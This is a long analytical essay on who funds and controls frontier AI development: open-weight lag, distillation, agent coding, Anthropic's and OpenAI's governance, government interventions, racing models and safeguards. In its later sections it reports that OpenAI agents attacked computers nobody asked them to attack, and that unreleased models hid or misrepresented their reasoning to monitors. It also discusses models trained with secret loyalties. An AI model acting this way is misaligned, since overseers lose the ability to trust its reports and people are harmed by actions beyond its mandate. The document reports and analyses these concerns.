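The Linux Foundation's *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* counted the changes to the kernel, the core of the system, by employer. Developers known to be unpaid made 8.2% of them, down from 14.6% in the 2012 edition, and people whose employer was unknown made another 4.1%. The foundation thought the unpaid share most likely fell because kernel developers were scarce, so anyone who proved able to contribute soon got a job offer. EleutherAI also lost people to job offers. These figures are old, but the news site LWN counts the changes in each new version of the kernel and still finds that company employees make most of them.

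Linux is much better evidence that many companies will pay for something none of them owns than that volunteers or small teams can replace large paid ones. Intel was the largest contributor in 2017, with about 13% of the changes, because it sells more chips if Linux runs well on them. Nvidia has a similar reason to support open AI models, and its $77 million for AI2 is consistent with that.

The arrangement is harder to copy for a frontier model, though. A programmer can fix one part of Linux without changing the rest and test it on an ordinary computer. A language model has no separate part for, say, chemistry, so improving it usually means more training on a large cluster. Intel paid for work on Linux that made its own product more useful, but the companies with the most relevant staff for a frontier model sell access to their own models, so they would be paying to create a free competitor.

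### How far behind are the smaller teams?

Teams that follow the leading AI developers may need fewer people than the leaders do, because they already know which ideas work. Open-weight models are a fair test of this, since most of the best ones come from smaller companies with less compute.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, a lag that had grown slightly since October 2025. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind.

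Developers that follow the leaders appear able to nearly match an earlier model with far less computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many calculations to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap, but the difference in computation looks real.

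Companies, not volunteers, built these models. The leading open-weight models in the index come from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with others from Google and OpenAI. Alibaba funds its team from its other businesses, Moonshot and DeepSeek have private and state-linked investors, and Z.ai is publicly traded. Epoch AI finds that China's leading AI firms also earn money from consumer apps, access to their models, business and government projects, licence fees, and extra sales of cloud computing and advertising. The four-month lag shows what a well-paid team of a few hundred people can achieve, but it is weak evidence of what an unpaid team could do.

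### Hiring, copying and distillation

*Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether a company with a tenth of a rival's compute can catch up by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI points out that a more efficient method helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

A follower would gain the most from better ideas of its own, because only they could put it in the lead. DeepSeek has invented several methods that save computation or memory, and a company short of chips has good reason to look for them. But testing an idea at scale takes compute, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Google and OpenAI came up with the modern language model architecture, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster.

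Followers can also copy the leaders by reading papers, hiring the leaders' staff, or working backwards from what a new model can do. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute. This helps small teams, but a copier still has to work out the missing details and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leaders make further progress. The leaders also hire from followers and read their papers.

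Distillation, in the loose sense that people in the industry use, means training one model on another's outputs:

1. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions.
2. It keeps the answers, often including the reasoning, and discards those it can tell are wrong.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1, using its answers to train smaller Qwen models that Alibaba had released. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition maths (MATH) and on graduate-level science (GPQA), where guessing would get 25%.

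| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The small models kept most of R1's skill at maths but lost much of its skill at science, probably because science questions depend more on stored knowledge and small models can store less. A follower can therefore look close to the frontier on some tests and be well behind on others, so the four-month average may make open-weight models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

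Distillation is cheap enough for volunteers. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At DeepSeek's early 2025 price of $2.19 per million tokens of R1 output, that many would have cost about $8,800. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 calculations, which would add less than $2,000 on H800s running at 25% of their peak speed. But as with AI2's Tülu 3, a company had already paid for the expensive initial training. Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on up to 18 trillion tokens, around 4,500 times as many.

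Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that the three approaches together probably don't close it. A leader can reserve its best model for its own staff or chosen customers, which would leave followers with a weaker model to distill from. Followers also still need their own compute and engineers for large-scale reinforcement learning.

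### Can AI agents do the work of the missing staff?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Counting code exaggerates the gain, since agents can write more code than a task needs. The increase still suggests that far fewer engineers could do what a large team did two years ago.

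Two software rewrites in 2026 suggest that a small team using AI can do work that once needed a larger one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the Bun software toolkit, describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so it had an interest in a good result. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

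That bill is roughly what Anthropic spends on an average employee in five weeks. A group like EleutherAI, with an annual budget of just under $3 million, could afford such a project but could not have hired a team for two years.

However, a rewrite is close to an ideal task for agents because they can check the new program against the old one. Research on a better model has no existing answer to check against. Someone has to choose which experiments are worth running, and often an idea can only be tested by using a lot of compute. Agents may write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but a volunteer group would still only have enough chips to run one or two.

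Anthropic's hiring also counts against the idea that agents make staff unnecessary, since the company added more than 4,000 people while Claude took over the coding. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that junior jobs made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Managers were looking more for judgement and independence, and less for specialist knowledge. Volunteer projects have often relied on keen beginners, who tend to have time to contribute but less judgement.

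Attention has become the scarce resource. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which is 20 hours in a 40-hour week. A volunteer who gave a project eight hours a week and ran as many agents would read less than half of the output and have no time left to act on it. Better tools for checking agents' work would help volunteers at least as much as employees.

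Agents also cost money every hour they run. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or about one doubling a month. Epoch AI found the same recent pace among OpenAI researchers. In April, the monthly value of Anthropic's use passed its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock.

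Anthropic doesn't charge itself those prices, as Neely points out. It pays only what the computers cost to run. An outside group has to pay the full price, persuade a company to give it credits, or run an open-weight model on its own machines and accept a weaker agent. Prices for a given level of ability keep falling, so a small team will be able to do this year's work much more cheaply next year, but by then the leaders will be using more agents with stronger models. Volunteers work for free, but someone still has to pay for inference, so the more of the work agents do, the less a team saves by relying on volunteers.

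## Does paying for AI bring control over it?

People who pay for frontier AI often expect some say over what the builder trains and releases. Money can buy votes, board seats or contract rights, and a chip supplier can threaten to stop deliveries. Governments and employees also have power over a builder, even if they pay nothing.

| Means of control | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Electing directors and deciding shareholder resolutions | A company can sell shares with few votes or none |
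| Board seats | Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Directors need staff who will work for them |
| Contracts | Attaching conditions to money or equipment | They cover only what both sides agreed beforehand |
| Supply of compute | Slowing or stopping the builder's work | The builder may have other suppliers |
| Law | Banning a release or restricting who may use a model | Courts can overturn an order |
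| Power to leave | Taking skills to another employer | Many people have to go, and someone has to hire them |

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has raised enormous sums while giving investors very little control. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warns these shareholders will usually have no effect on the result of a vote.

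Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares in total, so the seven founders together own about 9% of the company. If two-thirds of all shares are Class A, these shares raise the founders' part of the general vote to about 57%. On the same assumption, the people who bought $81 billion of shares in the public offering got about 5% of the company and 4% of the vote.

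The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, so the public could decide. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that founders can confidentially name ranked successors. Outsiders may therefore not know who is next in line.

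Shareholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elects the other four and can remove them, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of those seats needs a further approval. The trustees choose new trustees for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

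| Decision | Who makes it | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust | The founders and employees together |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders | Class A holders, if the founders are deadlocked |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust, by replacing its four directors |
| Training and releasing a model | Executives and staff | The board |

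In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them, and the first row follows that reading. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters.

Suppose Anthropic's trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they could not forbid the release themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to outvote the other three, or replace any who refused. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

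The trust can also lose its majority if a seat is empty. In early October 2026, it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a three-to-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust might have been able to dismiss him, because a vote on his own job would be an obvious conflict, but it could have lost a vote on a release.

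Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the trust has ever used its power against the founders. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust also has links to the people it oversees, because the trustees must notify a board committee of new appointments, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's independence rules to put her there.

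Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with as little as $2 million of a listed company's stock sue to enforce this duty. But judges generally defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, so a suit over the timing of a release would be hard to win.

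### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner. At the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected for its listing, those stakes were worth about $420 billion. Both companies hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no general vote. Even if all Class N shares could vote, Amazon and Google would together have only about 14% of the votes, because the founders would keep their 50.1%.

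Seven technology companies, including Google, Broadcom and AMD, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares when Anthropic listed. Including this sale, Anthropic expected to receive about $117 billion after fees. The buyers can sell their shares to an unrelated investor, who could then vote.

Anthropic may not have forced these terms on its suppliers. Large technology companies may prefer non-voting shares because competition authorities look more closely at investments that bring influence. In November 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic further because it found that Google did not have material influence over the company.

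Suppliers have more power through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A company that delayed a model for safety tests might miss such a target and lose the money. But Google's share purchase used up part of its commitment, leaving only $10 billion to come, much less than the $117 billion from the listing.

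Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips. Notes that Anthropic issues while it is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest instead of 9%. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so the first-year cost of a $1 billion note would be

1 billion × [(1 + 0.13 ÷ 4)^4 − 1] ≈ $136 million

At the normal rate it would be about $93 million. This gives Anthropic a good reason to keep to its contract but does not let Broadcom decide what Anthropic trains.

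A supplier could do much more harm by withholding chips, because a builder can raise money faster than it can replace a data centre. Anthropic reduces this risk by using several suppliers. In an announcement republished by GIC, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and further capacity from SpaceX. Losing one supplier would still be a serious setback, but that supplier would also lose one of the industry's largest customers. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contract rights to pressure Anthropic, though private pressure would be hard to see from outside.

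### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2019 structure also separated funding from control. The non-profit's board governed the new company, which advised investors in its documents to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. None of the company's investors could vote to stop them. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

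By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to set up a new research group under Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in which they threatened to join the group and said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Microsoft also had the computers they would need and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board could have kept control of the company, but the company might soon have had hardly any employees.

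Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting board observer, a position it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft's influence came mainly from its ability to hire the staff and give them computers. But the staff might have forced Altman's return without its help. Many wanted him back, and a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion would have let them sell some of their shares. The directors also weakened their case by never explaining in detail what Altman had done. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their powers but that his conduct did not require his removal.

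### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

Investors had more success when they attached conditions to money that OpenAI had not yet received. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not adopt a more conventional company structure by the end of the year.

OpenAI had announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. Later share sales have diluted these initial stakes:

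| Owner | Stake in October 2025 | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit) | 26% | All of them |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | None |

OpenAI's investors got the financial terms they wanted, while state officials preserved the non-profit's formal control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with conditions that let the non-profit's safety committee halt the release of a model. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

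SoftBank's condition may have mattered less than it appears, because OpenAI's managers also wanted to issue ordinary shares to raise more money. The foundation's control may also be weaker than it looks, since nearly all of its directors sat on the company's board when the new structure began and would be supervising themselves. If they tried to dismiss Altman again, the staff could still threaten to leave.

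### Meta's controlling founder

At Meta, one person can win every shareholder vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Mark Zuckerberg as another founder with extra votes. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. If he owns a fraction *f* of all shares, and nearly all of his are Class B, his part of the vote is about

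10*f* ÷ (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta, which gave him 61% of the votes. He would keep a majority of the votes as long as he owned more than about 9.1% of the company. Meta could therefore issue enough new Class A shares to increase its total by nearly half before he lost control. Anthropic's chief executive owned only about 2% of his company in August 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), and needs at least three other founders to agree with him. Meta also has no trust that could elect a majority of the board against Zuckerberg's wishes.

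Shareholders can still influence Zuckerberg by selling. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had fallen sharply, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking the company to cut its staff by a fifth and spend no more than $5 billion a year on virtual worlds. Two weeks later Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff, though falling advertising revenue might have led him to cut jobs anyway. He kept funding virtual reality, the project that had annoyed investors most, and the division developing it lost $16 billion the next year.

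### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department was a paying customer but could not make Anthropic accept its terms. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the department ended their agreement, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million.

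In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. This could have cost Anthropic much more than the contract, because other companies that sell to the military might have had to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

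AskHoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the Pentagon had acted under two supply-chain laws, so the ruling may not have ended the dispute. The ruling also did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic again. The case shows that a builder with many other customers can refuse a large one, and that courts can limit how the government responds. A start-up that depended on military contracts might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

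### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

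The order's legal basis was doubtful. US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when it happens inside the country. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that someone who might later ask a model a question has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could have tried to control the models as listed items instead, but it had rescinded the relevant rule in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that outsiders could not easily judge the department's reasoning because the government had not published the order.

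On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

The government could stop the models without paying for them, but its reasons for doing so are less clear. Officials may have been genuinely worried about security, since Mythos was good at finding ways to hack software, and their request to OpenAI suggests that they were not interested only in Anthropic. But the order came while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still fighting in court. Newstex reports that some observers suspected the government acted out of resentment, and that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wondered whether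 the White House was using the law to punish the company.

### When money brings control

Funders gain the most control when a builder needs money soon and has no good alternative. Elon Musk could pressure OpenAI in 2017 by withholding donations, and SoftBank could threaten to withhold $20 billion. Anthropic was in a much stronger position in 2026 because so many investors wanted its shares that it could sell them while giving up little or no power. Bostrom's proposed share classes would also separate profits from votes, though his plan would give countries a larger role.

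Shares give especially little control when founders have special voting rights. If Anthropic gave the US government 5% of its stock in Class A shares, as in the proposals for federal stakes, the government would have less than 4% of the general vote. It had far more influence in June, when it owned no shares.

But the government's power in June was mostly the power to stop things. A government can use an export order to take a model off the market, but not to make researchers build a better one or to choose which experiments they run. Staff who threaten to resign are similarly limited, since they can block a decision more easily than they can run the company. A sponsor that wants to direct the work needs managers who will follow its instructions and employees who will stay.

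Investors could gain more power over Anthropic if it stopped growing. The $117 billion from the listing would cover about a quarter of the $447.5 billion in compute payments due by 2030, and the company expects customers to pay most of the rest. If customers didn't, new investors could ask the founders to give up the Class F share in return for funding. The founders could refuse, but the company might then have to cancel chip orders and fall behind.

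## Which sponsor makes catastrophe or abuse of power less likely?

A sponsor could do great harm by rushing a dangerous system into use, letting someone steal it, or using it to gain power that nobody can take back. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Merging all the builders, for example, would stop them racing each other but leave a single organisation in charge.

### Haste

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. It has these rules:

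- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

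Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε* ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

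*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own recklessness. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
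| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model also becomes more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Frontier AI looks most like this case, because companies publish test scores and release competing models within months of one another.

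The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model leaves out incompetence and what the winner does with a working AI, and in it a team with no rivals is perfectly safe. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected in *AI arms race* that a system may need some safety to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator.

Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. A shared project that included the main rivals would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. A national project would merge only one country's teams and might make foreign ones more hostile. In the bottom row of the table, replacing five teams at *e* = 0.5 with two at *e* = 1 reduces the risk only from 45% to 42%.

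How much reason a belief-driven group has to race depends a lot on what it believes. A group that wants safe AI built, no matter who builds it, has little reason to race, but one convinced that only its own members can be trusted has as much reason as any company, and perhaps more. Open collectives are too far behind the frontier to be serious competitors.

### Anthropic and its critics

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while itself warning that such AI could escape human control, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include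 campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who want AI as fast as possible.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of dropping, in February, its commitments to pause development even if its competitors did not. The second charge fits the racing model well, since a company that pauses alone gives up its lead. But the signatures do not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and the statement's introduction describes them as racing too.

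Anthropic's chief executive defends the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts good staff and competitors copy its methods. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

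In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he now wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like employees', whatever its competitors did. But limiting the pace of progress would require agreement among companies and help from governments.

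In his reply, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), MIRI president Nate Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. By that test, Amodei's call for speed limits counts in Anthropic's favour, but dropping the pause commitments counts against it, as does lobbying against safety bills, if that charge is true.

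### Fears about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profit over safety.

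Anonymous interviews cannot show how common these fears are among more than 8,000 employees, but the companies' replies suggest that the problem is real. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, so companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had already described a letter asking for government help to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and reported that competing laboratories increasingly shared Anthropic's worry.

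One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe", because a model can do harm before its release. Keeping the models inside would also give a few thousand employees abilities that nobody else had. A government project that kept its models secret would have the same problem, and its leaders would also control an army.

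### Theft

Aschenbrenner thought the need to stop foreign spies was almost enough to justify a government project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one merged project with several and finds the security case much less certain. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could give it the best protection available.

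Simple arithmetic also favours merging. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of losing its model to thieves in a year, the chance that at least one would lose it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Merging five projects into one would make a model theft more likely only if the single project were more than about four times as easy to steal from as each of the five. However, thieves who stole from the least secure of the five might get only the fifth-best model.

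A merged project would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it sooner and with more resources. Every employee and building gives spies another way in, and a very large project could have more of both than several smaller ones. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that merging would probably help more against ordinary criminals than against China, which has excellent spies and would have the strongest motive.

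A shared project would also have to vet staff from several countries, and one careless member could expose everyone's work. Members of a belief-driven group might be loyal enough to keep its secrets, but the group would still need defences against hackers and money for guarded data centres. Open collectives publish their models, which makes them available even to people who would otherwise have to steal them.

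### Concentration of power

Merging the Western projects would remove several checks on power at once. Forethought describes three effects:

- **Fewer independent experts.** Competitors have the skill to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. Without them, leaders could more easily give a model a secret loyalty, which means training it to favour one person or group while it appears to serve everyone.
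- **Less access.** Competing companies have to sell good models to keep up. A monopoly could keep its best model for itself.
- **Closer ties to the government.** There is only one US president, who could supervise one project much more closely than five. The project and the government would become less independent of each other.

At worst, a small group could use a merged project to seize permanent control of the country. Its designers could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by restricting its legal powers. But unlike a company that needs the money, a monopoly would sell its models only as long as the rules required it. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough.

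Its best guess was therefore that merging would do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. The answer depends mainly on these uncertainties:

- **China's response.** Combining all the chips could give the United States a bigger lead and more time to pause, but bureaucracy could slow the project and China might merge its own developers. Politicians who had justified the project as a race might also refuse to pause.
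- **Regulation.** Forethought thought it fairly feasible to limit harmful racing between companies by law. Two years later, Amodei was still proposing an outline for such a law.
- **Security.** Several companies might be impossible to protect well enough, even with the government's help.
- **The size of each danger.** Forethought's writers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates.

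The last of these may matter most. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI is likely to kill everyone should accept more concentrated power in return for less rushed development. Forethought's own 2026 plan for a shared project makes this trade, and relies on the founding countries' power to block major decisions. That is a better check than relying on one president, if the host country obeys the votes.

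Governments could also limit a leading company without merging it with its competitors. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). This would make it harder for one company to dominate. But in the racing model, a leader with a smaller lead takes less care, so spreading power this way could also lead companies to rush.

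Open collectives concentrate power the least. A company with close competitors has less freedom to abuse its power than a monopoly, even if its founders control most of the votes. A belief-driven group might be the worst owner of a very powerful AI, because members who think their leader is saving the world are unlikely to object to how the leader uses it.

### Safeguards for a government project

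*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards for a US government project without taking a position on whether there should be one. Several would also work in a company.

| Safeguard | What it would involve | Would it work in a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report dangerous abilities to leaders and auditors, and can contest decisions safely | Yes, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
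| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run | Yes for short pauses; long ones could lose customers |
| Binding board | Technical experts approve every major step | Only if the law or the owners gave it that power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk | Yes |
| Crisis planning | Specialists track foreign projects and plan for theft, threats of war and coups | Partly; diplomacy is a job for governments |
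| Verification research | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | Mostly a job for governments and chip makers |
| Plan for automated research | Leaders limit how much AI can speed up AI research | Yes, but competitors could overtake |

The emergency pause resembles Toyota's rule that any worker on the line can stop production by pulling a cord. An employee who stopped a training run would have to justify it to the safety teams, perhaps within an hour, and only the board could extend the pause indefinitely. The colleague who carried out orders to pause would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

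The board would vote before training began, after its first stage, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Nuclear engineers already have to make this kind of case, showing that a reactor design would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a full safety case for an AI much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project would have to pause.

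A binding board would be the hardest safeguard for a company to copy. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can technically delay or stop a release on safety grounds. But the trustees have no say in day-to-day decisions, so they would probably have to act through the directors they elect. A former employee doubted that the trust has "any meaningful power". Anthropic's outside evaluators are closer to the proposed audit team, because their job is to check and report.

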